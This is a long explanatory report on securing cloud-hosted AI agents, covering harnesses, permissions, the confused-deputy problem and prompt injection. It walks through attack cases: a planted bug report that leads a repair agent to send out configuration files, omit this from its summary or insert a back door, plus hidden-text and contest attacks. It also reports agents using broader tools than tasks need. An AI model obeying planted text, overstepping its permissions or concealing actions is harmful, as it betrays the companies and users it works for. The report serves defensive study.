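# Security of cloud-hosted AI agents: risks, defences, governance and the security market

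## How an AI agent runs in the cloud

A cloud-hosted AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools on rented computers, using credentials that let it read data and change systems. Companies use such agents to fix software bugs, answer customers and investigate failures in other computer systems. The agent runs in a data centre of a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, often with nobody watching. Much of the work of securing it is the same as for any rented computer. The new difficulty is that a language model chooses the next action, and any text the model reads can affect that choice.

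### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message. To turn it into an agent, developers add a harness, which is software that connects the model to tools. At each turn, the harness sends the model its instructions, a record of the work so far and a list of the available tools. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call in a fixed format, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends everything to the model again. A long task may take hundreds of turns.

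A tool is any function the harness can run for the model, such as searching a database, editing a file or calling another company's service. One tool, the shell, runs any command it receives as text, so it can do the work of many other tools. Commands and file edits run on a real or simulated computer called the execution environment. The last part is the agent's permissions, meaning what the environment and other systems allow the agent to read or change. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, code that an agent writes can reach the files, credentials and network available to its environment.

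Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, defines an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the set of tools, E the execution environment and P the authority available to the agent. Risk arises when an agent has more authority than its task needs and uses the excess through its tools, particularly where untrusted text influences the model. The formula is useful, but it leaves out the harness. This omission matters because a company can use the harness to refuse a request before it runs, and the harness often holds the keys.

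The harness's location also affects security. The first design described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* put the harness, the session record and the execution environment in one place. Code that the model wrote ran beside the credentials, so an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment to obtain them. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the execution environment, and now keeps the credentials where the model's code cannot reach them. Moving the harness also cut the median wait before a response starts by roughly 60%, because the harness no longer has to wait for an environment to start up.

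### Some cloud vocabulary

Cloud providers rent out computers mostly as virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. One physical server can run many of them. A container is a lighter alternative that keeps a program and the files it needs separate from other programs, but the containers on a machine normally share the core of one operating system. AgentCore Runtime, an AWS service for hosting agents, gives each user session its own small virtual machine and destroys it afterwards, according to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*. Vendors tend to call any execution environment a "sandbox", but the word fits better when the environment can communicate with other systems only through permitted channels.

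A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on, such as permission to read one storage folder and write to one log. A token is a digital credential that proves to a service what its holder may do, often for a limited time. (It is unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model processes.) A secret is any value, such as a password or token, that works for whoever has it and so must stay confidential. On AgentCore Runtime, a program in the virtual machine gets the credentials of the agent's role by requesting them from a fixed local address. AWS warns that any code running in the machine can do the same.

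A log is a time-ordered record of events, and one action may appear in several logs. AWS records who called the agent service in one log and which command ran in another, so an investigator has to match the entries by request ID.

Software companies keep their code in a repository, which also stores the history of every change. Programmers work on a branch, a separate line of changes, and then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. An automated build-and-deploy pipeline, known as CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), turns the code into a working program, tests it and installs it on the live machines that customers use. Because the pipeline changes live systems, it needs powerful credentials of its own, and the right to start it is valuable to an attacker.

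### The Model Context Protocol

Agents once needed custom code for each new data source. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered a single open standard to replace these separate connections. The standard, MCP for short, divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent. It creates a separate client to communicate with each server. A server is a program that offers tools or data, such as a search of a company's bug reports.

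Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policy and handles the user's consent, and a server should see neither the whole conversation nor the other servers. This does not fully isolate the servers, because the same model can receive results from all of them, and text from one server can still influence the model's calls to another.

A new version of the Model Context Protocol came out in July 2026. Each request is now self-contained and names its tool in a header, so a company can put a checkpoint in the path that admits or refuses calls by tool name without reading their contents. In announcing the version, the maintainers put downloads of the main development kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

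### Three hosting arrangements

Companies differ in how much of this machinery they run themselves. Some buy the agent as a finished service. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, sells one called Copilot cloud agent. A customer assigns it a task, or sets it to start whenever someone opens an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests). According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it then works for at most 59 minutes in a temporary environment. GitHub also fixes most of the agent's limits. The agent can send changes to only one branch and cannot merge its own pull requests. By default, its changes do not trigger automated workflows until a person with write access has reviewed the code and approved the run, but customers can turn this safeguard off.

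On a managed platform, the customer designs the agent and the provider runs it. On Microsoft's platform, the customer packs its agent code into a container image, the template from which containers start. The platform supplies the computing power and gives the agent its own identity and a network address. Other platforms take on more of the work. In September 2026, OpenAI began running the harness for its customers, who supply the task and the tools and choose an environment (OpenAI, *Introducing the Agents API*, 2026).

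A company can also rent bare virtual machines and install everything itself. It picks the harness, writes the network rules and stores the credentials, while the cloud provider manages the physical servers and the software that divides them into virtual machines. The harness usually sends each model request over the network to a model developer, but the company can instead run a downloadable model on its own machines.

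| Part | Finished service | Managed platform | Company's own rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, with some choice for the customer | Customer chooses; provider or model developer runs it | Company chooses; a model developer usually runs it |
| Harness | Provider | Provider or customer, depending on the platform | Company |
| Tools | Provider sets defaults; customer can add more | Customer | Company |
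| Execution environment | Provider | Provider runs it; customer configures it | Company, on the provider's hardware |
| Permissions | Provider sets the ceiling; customer grants access below it | Customer | Company |
| Logs | Provider records; customer can read | Provider supplies the logging service; customer sets it up and reviews | Company |

Many real set-ups don't fit neatly into one column. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a set-up in which Anthropic runs the agent, while a program on the customer's machines fetches tool calls from a queue, runs them and sends back the results. The name "self-hosted" is slightly misleading, because the tools' inputs and outputs still pass through Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Security model*, the customer is responsible for hardening the environment and limiting which outside addresses it can contact. AWS offers a similar intermediate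 option, in which agents run on machines in the customer's own account. Agents that share one of these machines can read one another's credentials, according to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*.

Contracts mostly make each party responsible for the parts of the system it controls. Google Cloud leaves access controls and application monitoring to the customer. AWS also makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection, which is text that an attacker places in an agent's input so that the model treats it as an instruction.

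### Compared with a chatbot or a laptop

A plain chatbot produces text, so its mistakes do harm only when somebody believes them or acts on them, whereas an agent can delete a file or change a setting by mistake. An agent also reads documents, web pages and program output that strangers may have written, while a chatbot reads mainly what its user types. Some agents differ little from chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, a customer can run an agent with no execution environment, and an agent of that sort, which answers questions and calls a few outside services, is close to a chatbot with a search function. The security risk depends more on what the tools are permitted to do than on whether the product is called an agent.

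Agents also run on personal computers, where a programmer may let one edit local files under the programmer's own login. Moving the same agent to the cloud removes some dangers. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can run in either place. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version runs in an isolated container with no access to the customer's own computer or to unrelated data, while the local version relies on restrictions in the computer's operating system. The cloud version also works in two phases. Set-up scripts first install the software the task needs, using any secrets the customer has stored. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the platform removes those secrets before the agent starts, and internet access is off by default from then on. *Agent internet access*, also from OpenAI, lists prompt injection and the theft of code among the reasons for restricting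 access.

An agent is probably easier to confine in the cloud than on a laptop, but harder to monitor. The cloud also adds risks, because an agent there can start without a person, run in many copies at once and hold a role with access to a company's live systems. A programmer may well see on the screen when a laptop agent goes wrong, but nobody is watching when a bug report starts a cloud agent at three in the morning.

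### The repair agent

A software company might keep a public list of bug reports that anyone can add to and a private repository for its code. It could then build a repair agent on a managed platform. The agent reads the public reports, edits the private code, runs tests in a container and can start the deployment pipeline. This example combines two cases from Goel, a coding agent with shell access and a development agent that can trigger CI/CD. The repair agent also has more freedom than GitHub gives Copilot cloud agent by default. GitHub always filters out comments from users without write access to the repository before they reach Copilot, whereas the repair agent reads whatever the public writes.

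Suppose a user reports that the product crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe.

1. The bug tracker notifies the harness, which starts a session and a fresh container. So far the harness has read only the report's number. The platform attaches the agent's role to the container, and the role permits it to write logs and download the company's software packages.
2. The harness fetches the report and its comments with a tracker token that permits reading only. All of this text comes from the public. The harness adds the company's standing instructions and sends everything to the model, using an API key, a secret that identifies the company to the model's developer.
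3. The harness copies the private repository into the container with a repository token, which permits reading and writing in that one repository. Anthropic's hosted service connects the container to the repository during set-up, so that the agent never handles the token. The agent can still send changes over the connection, so the precaution makes the token harder to steal without preventing its misuse.
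4. The model asks for searches and file edits, and the harness runs them in the container. The data are now source code, configuration files and notes that earlier programmers left behind. Edits to a local copy need no credential, though the credentials of the agent's role remain within reach.
5. The harness runs the tests in the container. They execute the company's code along with the outside packages it depends on, and they log in to a test database with a password that the company keeps as a secret. The model reads the results and any error messages.
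6. Once the tests pass, the harness sends the changes to a new branch and opens a pull request, again with the repository token.
7. The agent starts the pipeline with a pipeline token, which permits it to do that and to read the pipeline's log. The pipeline builds the program and installs it on the live machines with a deployment role of its own. The agent never holds the deployment role, but it can set off a process that does.
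8. The harness saves the session log with the role's credentials, and the platform destroys the container.

No person has to approve anything. A single session handles both a stranger's text and the company's private code, and it can change the live product. Each permission has a sensible reason, but the company could have split them among separate sessions so that the one reading the public's reports cannot deploy.

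### The limits of the subject

The security of hosted agents covers attacks on them, through them and by them. A thief who steals the repository token attacks the repair agent's own system. Someone who writes a bug report containing instructions to copy private code to an outside address attacks the company through the agent. An agent can also break into a system, or otherwise exceed its permitted scope, without instructions from its operator or an attacker. Flaws in the underlying cloud software also belong to the subject when they let an agent escape its environment, although Goel's narrower definition excludes them.

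This report covers criminals who take over or target a cloud-hosted agent, such as the repair agent. It does not cover their other uses of AI, such as having a chatbot write deceptive emails or running a private agent to look for badly protected servers.

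## Authority an agent inherits from its surroundings

In a single session, the repair agent uses a role, three tokens, a model API key and a database password. Security engineers assess such collections of permissions with ideas much older than language models.

### Ambient authority, least privilege and the confused deputy

Ambient authority means permissions that any program in an environment can use merely because it runs there. One example is the role attached to the repair agent's container, which a third-party package that runs during the tests can use as easily as the agent can.

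Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it as a design principle for shared computers. The repair agent breaks the rule whenever it corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation while holding a token that can start the deployment pipeline.

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. The company's compiler, which translated source code into a form the computer could run, kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the staff let it write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's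 billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to that folder.

Hardy found no check on file names that would have solved the problem. The folder did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, some users might have good reason to write there, and the list of sensitive files would keep growing. The compiler held authority from both the user and the company, and had no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and entitles the holder to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, a user would have had to supply a ticket that the user did not have.

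The repair agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The company lets it read private code, but a stranger writes the bug report. If the stranger asks in the report for a configuration file to be sent to an outside address "for diagnosis" and the agent sends it, the stranger has used the company's permissions to obtain the file. Capabilities would probably help less here, because the compiler's code handled its two output files separately, whereas a language model receives the company's instructions and the stranger's report in one stretch of text.

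A company can fix one of these problems and still have the others. A container role that can only write logs may satisfy least privilege, but its authority is still ambient. If the company moves the repository token from the container to the harness, programs in the container can no longer pick it up, but the agent can still write to the whole repository. An agent with exactly the permissions it needs can still be a confused deputy. The repair agent has to be able to change the code, and a stranger may talk it into adding a back door.

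### Goel's categories and scenarios

Goel traces the danger to P, the agent's authority, and assumes that the agent is well-meaning but fallible, that attackers can influence only what it reads, and that the cloud software works as designed. Goel sorts the risks into six categories, shown here with examples from the repair agent.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability–intent mismatch | The agent has stronger tools than its job requires | It uses the shell to read files unrelated to the bug |
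| Ambient authority leakage | Tools pick up credentials from the environment | A package requests the role's credentials during the tests |
| Indirect secret exposure | Secrets escape through logs, errors or replies | A failed test prints the database password |
| State persistence and propagation | A change outlasts the session | The agent edits a setting that the live product uses |
| Prompt injection and instruction override | Outside text displaces the agent's instructions | The agent runs commands from a bug report |
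| Composition and chaining | Harmless steps combine into a harmful one | The agent reads private code, then requests a web address that contains it |

Goel acknowledges that the categories overlap. They also mix methods of attack, such as prompt injection, with forms of damage, such as secret exposure. One incident can easily fit four of them, so the list works better as a checklist than for counting incidents.

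Three scenarios show how the risks combine. In the first, a coding agent needs a shell to run tests, and its environment contains API keys. An attacker puts commands in the project's introductory file, and the agent runs them as part of its analysis and sends the keys out with its requests. The second involves a development agent that can start pipelines. In the third, an assistant serves a whole company using company-wide credentials. An employee who cannot open a repository can ask the assistant for its contents, and so can anyone who steals that employee's account. Like Hardy's compiler, the assistant uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Goel's remedies include tokens that limit the assistant to the rights of the person asking.

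### How a pipeline multiplies an agent's power

Even if the company cuts the repair agent's container off from the outside network and removes its role, the harness can still send the agent's changes to a branch and start the pipeline. The pipeline then runs files that the agent wrote, including tests and perhaps build scripts, on other machines that have the deployment role. A command that the agent adds to a build script may run with permission to change the live product. The agent can also read the pipeline's log, which may contain secrets that the script printed, then revise the script and try again.

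*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the deployment to do, directly or through credentials and tool servers within its reach. By this definition, the repair agent's authority includes whatever its files can make the pipeline do. GitHub's default approval step for Copilot reduces that part of its authority, but isolating the container does not.

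Agents also run inside pipelines. On GitHub, files called workflows define what these pipelines do. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines 13,392 workflows that call AI-assisted components. GitHub now has a format for such agents, which *GH-AWTrace* (2026) describes. A single file sets the agent's task, the event that starts it, its permissions and its allowed outputs, so a reviewer can at least see them together.

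### The experiment

Goel tested these risks with a simple agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with five tools for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without protection and ten times with it, for a total of 80 runs. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by using a privileged tool unnecessarily, reading a secret or sending data out.

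| Scenario | Protection | Unsafe runs, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell available where file tools would do | List of permitted tools | 40%, 0% | 70%, 60% | +36.4 s |
| Instructions planted in repository files | Content filter | 90%, 50% | 100%, 100% | +3,218.6 s |
| Secrets in the environment's settings | Removal of the secrets | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% | +22.7 s |
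| Pipeline script that sends secrets out | Policy check | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% | −207.9 s |

No run leaked a secret in the shell scenario. In the other three scenarios, the share of runs that leaked a secret equalled the share of unsafe runs. The content filter was slow because the agent kept retrying around the filtered text. The policy check saved time by reducing exploratory tool calls. Goel does not specify whether the times are averages per run or totals.

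Each cell has only ten runs, so the drop in completed tasks from 70% to 60% is a single run. Zero unsafe runs in ten is also compatible with a substantial failure rate. If a protection fails with probability p, the chance of ten safe runs in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 0.26, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%. It would take 299 safe runs in a row to bring the bound below 1%. The evidence for the content filter is weaker still. Unsafe runs fell from nine to five, but under Fisher's exact test, a drop at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the filter had no effect.

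Statistics matter less where the protection removes the means of harm, because an agent cannot call a tool that the harness blocks or read a secret that is no longer in the environment. The 26% bound is more worrying for the policy check, which has to recognise a harmful script, and a real attacker could keep rewriting the script until it passed.

### Is the risk mostly architectural?

Goel concludes that many of the risks come from how companies deploy agents rather than from new kinds of software flaw. In Goel's argument, agents hold more authority than their tasks need and text from outsiders can steer them, so an outsider can do harm through an agent even when every program works as designed.

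Excess authority is well documented, though much of the evidence concerns ordinary software. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's finding that identities in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows over-privileged. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that can by default call any tool at any time. Parkinson and colleagues note that one common type of GitHub token lets an agent use about 40 tools in every repository its user can access, and that 16 of those tools can write. To summarise one repository's open issues, the agent needs two read-only tools.

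Agents also use excess privileges when nobody is attacking them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could complete the task. Six models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of cases, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models used broad tools more often after failures, even though these were temporary faults such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in 5 cases, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The scoring is strict, since many engineers would also try something else after two failures. Even so, the study supports Goel's shell scenario with far more cases.

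Outside text can steer an agent. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented the attack.

Harm of this kind can therefore happen without a conventional software flaw, unless a model's tendency to follow planted text counts as a flaw in itself. Goel's analysis does not show that most harm happens this way. It leaves out software vulnerabilities, so it could not have found that they matter more, and it does not include the count of real incidents by cause that would settle the point. In the experiment, removing authority worked better than filtering text, and a company can remove authority without waiting for a better model.

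Restricting an agent's authority can make it less effective even at tasks that do not require that authority. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full control of the machine and then under tighter rules. The strictest level restricted network addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. At least 82 of the tasks remained solvable, but every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Losing administrator rights accounted for about 15 of the 18 points that GPT-5.6 Luna lost. The agents learned of the restrictions only when commands failed, so clear instructions in advance might recover some of the loss.

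A harder objection is that nobody knows in advance which permissions a task will need. A conventional program does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can act as almost any program. The repair agent might need access to a single file to fix one bug and permission to change a database to fix the next.

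Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tried to predict which permissions a task needs from the wording of the task, using 600 invented office tasks and 15 possible permissions. Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by severity, and adding a small trained model raised this to 84.4%. But the 84.4% includes permissions that the system removed by mistake, and 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, more than twice the 10% limit Noyan had set for practical use. Worse, the predictor grants too many permissions when an attacker has tampered with the task description, which for the repair agent is a stranger's bug report.

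Some of the uncertainty exists only because nobody has written the limits down. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports on systems in which a language model decides whether to approve an agent's action. Adding authorisation rules for 132 actions that had lacked them cut the share of violations that got through from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the systems also blocked fewer legitimate actions. A company can also test which permissions a recurring job needs. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method that runs a coding task with all the requested permissions, removes one, reruns the task from the same starting point and applies the same tests to both results. The company could try this on last year's bug reports before deciding whether the repair agent needs its pipeline token.

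### Permissions for each step

When an agent's tasks aren't known in advance, the harness can also grant permissions one step at a time instead of fixing them at the start. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends giving the part of an agent that carries out a plan only the tools it needs for its current step.

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, built and tested a system of this kind. Before deployment, it lists the agent's tools, checks what each one really does and labels it low-risk if it only reads or high-risk if it changes something. At each step, the system looks at the calls the agent proposes:

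- If all are low-risk, the agent keeps access to every low-risk tool.
- If all are high-risk, it gets only the tools it proposed.
- If the proposal mixes the two, the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

A separate language model then approves or rejects each high-risk call, using a short summary of the task's progress.

Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with 629 attacked versions. Under the main attack, planted instructions succeeded 2.3% of the time with AgenTRIM, down from 24.3% without it. Task completion without an attack rose from 71.1% to 77.1%, so tighter permissions did not make this agent less useful. The agent took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much to run.

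The filter restricts the agent less than the phrase "least privilege" suggests. If planted text persuades the agent to propose a single high-risk call, the filter makes that tool available, and only the second model can stop the call. That model's summary draws on tool results, which may include the attacker's text. The low-risk label is another weak point. Most of the successful attacks used one instruction, which told the agent to visit a web page and worked about half the time. Visiting a page counts as reading, but for a company with private code, reading can itself be harmful, and a web request can send the code outside the company.

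Finer permissions narrow the gap. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) proposes authorising a specific operation, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob, rather than transfers in general. The repair agent could likewise be allowed to write only to one named branch. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated request may be for a wider permission than the user intended. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare these systems. It argues that tests should measure false refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped.

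Another weakness of per-step permissions is that an agent keeps what it has learned after a permission is withdrawn. The repair agent could read private code in one step, lose permission to read it, and send it out in the next. Parkinson and colleagues deal with this by tracking three properties of a session: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to communicate outside or change something. A property stays with the session even after the permission behind it ends. Extra permissions draw on a limited budget, and the amount each one uses is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the three properties that the session would have if the request were granted. The factor is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. The system refuses any request that would give the session all three.

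The repair agent as designed has all three, so this rule would force the company to divide the work among sessions. The scheme is an untested proposal, and its designers acknowledge that it cannot follow data passed to an unrelated agent. A summary of the bug report could still carry a stranger's instructions into the session that deploys.

An agent with well-chosen permissions can still be misled by false information. In a test of healthcare agents, *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) found that a more restricted workflow reduced some attacks but did not reduce manipulation of diagnoses through the data fields the agent read. Similarly, a convincing report of a nonexistent bug can lead the repair agent to make a harmful change using only its permission to edit the code.

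## Prompt injection and why it is hard to stop

Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction, is the simplest way to turn an AI agent into a confused deputy. The attacker only has to write something that the agent will read, without stealing a password or breaking any software.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker talks to the agent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an account of a public contest to break AI agents, shows a user persuading a medical assistant to open another patient's records. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves text where the agent will come across it, such as in a web page, an email, a code comment or the description of a tool. US officials also call this "agent hijacking", for example in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*,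 from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The repair agent faces the indirect kind, because the people who file bug reports don't interact with it directly.

Jailbreaking overlaps with prompt injection but is a different attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by whose wishes the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user seeks something the model's developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider turns the system against its user. A model can learn to recognise a request for weapon instructions because it is suspicious whoever makes it. An injected request can be harder to recognise because it may only be to delete a file or forward a message, which is ordinary when the right person asks.

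### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed in the "name" box, a visitor can type SQL there and the database will run it.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the placeholder. Because the command is already fixed by then, the database can store the text or search for it but will never run it.

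A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the company's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence, and predicts what comes next from all of it. A developer can label the stranger's text as data, but the label is just more input. For this reason, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025, David C sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as developers have mitigated SQL injection.

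David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's capabilities would have fixed Tymshare's compiler, but a company that uses a language model has to assume that somebody will manage to confuse it, and limit what that person can gain. The warning is partly based on the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites but few of those sites had protected themselves. Safer defaults came only after a decade of break-ins, and companies are now adding language models to their products in much the same way.

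### A planted bug report

Suppose an attacker wrote the report about apostrophes in customers' names. The crash is real, so the agent has a legitimate task. Further down, the report describes what looks like the company's usual procedure for diagnosing such crashes, which includes collecting the configuration files and sending them to a specified address.

When the model receives the report, it treats the procedure as part of the task and issues a call to read the files. The harness runs the call because the agent reads files on every task. The next call sends their contents out in a web request. The agent then fixes the apostrophe bug, opens a pull request and writes a summary that mentions only the fix.

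The agent used every credential for actions the company had issued it to allow, and no log contains a refused request. Another attacker might instead leave the configuration files alone and write in the report that a proper fix needs an extra way for support staff to log in. The agent would then write, test and deploy the back door itself.

### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

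- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away.

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data only if the agent reads text from outsiders, has access to private data, and can communicate externally. If the agent reads only what its owner wrote, the attacker can't give it instructions. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, and without external communication the agent can't send the data out.

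Willison also describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page explaining how to connect some software contained instructions in type one pixel high. Google's Gemini model read them, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and used a browser agent to send both to a malicious site. The demonstration shows that the ability to visit a web page can be enough to count as "a way to communicate". Researchers staged the attack, so it is not evidence of how often criminals do the same.

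The trifecta covers only theft. If the company cut the repair agent off from outside addresses, the configuration files would be safe, but the agent could still deploy a back door. The scheme by Parkinson and colleagues covers both cases because it groups the power to change something with the power to communicate.

David C reports a stricter rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes. After opening a public bug report, the repair agent would have only the rights of a member of the public, who cannot see the private code. To follow this rule, the company would have to use one session to read the report and another to edit the code, and decide what may pass between them.

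### Could a better model solve the problem?

The argument that prompt injection cannot be completely fixed inside the model has three premises. Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The model learns in training to tell them apart, but it sometimes makes mistakes. Attackers can keep rewording their text until the model mistakes it for an instruction. If all three premises are true, a patient attacker will eventually succeed.

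Developers already put special markers around each party's text, and they could try to replace the single channel by training a model to obey only the text between the right markers. StruQ, a published defence, takes this approach. Nasr and colleagues broke it in every case they tried, and their attacks on models trained this way mostly worked by imitating a system-level message. A better design might resist imitation. But unlike a database, which never needs to run a customer's name as a command, an agent has to take some direction from the data it reads. For example, a repair agent has to follow the steps in a bug report, such as which page to open and what to type, to reproduce a crash. Even a model with two truly separate channels would therefore have to judge which of a stranger's suggestions to follow.

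The objection to the second premise is that the judgement may become good enough. Companies already rely on employees, whom a caller can also deceive. The best evidence comes from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against it as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. This would put the true success rate below about 2.3% with 95% confidence if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, but real attackers do not choose their attacks at random. Copies of a model also behave more alike than employees do. An attacker can test attacks on one copy in private, and a text that deceives it has a fair chance of deceiving the others.

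Nasr and colleagues tested whether defences hold up when attackers adapt to them. They took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported almost no successful attacks, and designed attacks against each. One method had a language model propose attack texts, scored them and varied the best ones. Another used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for successful attacks. More than 500 people also took part in an online contest. Against most of the defences, over 90% of the tuned attacks succeeded. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers between them succeeded every time.

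These attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked detectors they could see the detector's confidence score after each try. An outsider who attacks the repair agent through its bug tracker lacks these advantages and sees little more than whether the company fixed the bug. Defenders can adapt too. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by self-play and used to find weaknesses before release. The same page reports that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a near-perfect score on one of them is now weak evidence of safety.

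The argument shows that nobody can guarantee a model will resist prompt injection in the way a parameterised query guarantees that a database will resist SQL injection. Even without such a guarantee, the success rate of attacks can fall, and it has fallen a good deal.

### How often attacks succeed

The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest to test indirect injection with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Competing for a prize pool of $40,000, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved agents with specialised tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard. Each scenario was a conversation already in progress, with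 one gap for the attacker's text in a place that an outsider could plausibly control. In one type of coding scenario, the user wanted a bug fixed and the attacker had to get the agent to insert a back door.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the tool calls, and a language model graded the reply.

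Participants succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% of attempts) and hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus in 13 of them. Coding agents were the most resistant, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding, compared with 4.8% for agents with specialised tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a similar overall rate for the earlier contest, with over 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attacks on 22 models.

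The percentages are hard to apply to real deployments. The participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. But the requirement to hide the attack makes the models look safer than they were, since an attacker who has already stolen source code may not care whether the agent later reveals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining criteria in roughly half of those.

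The contest also tested whether attacks transfer between models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded with minor changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, which with 13 models could easily be chance (p = 0.3). The developer's training methods seem to matter more than capability.

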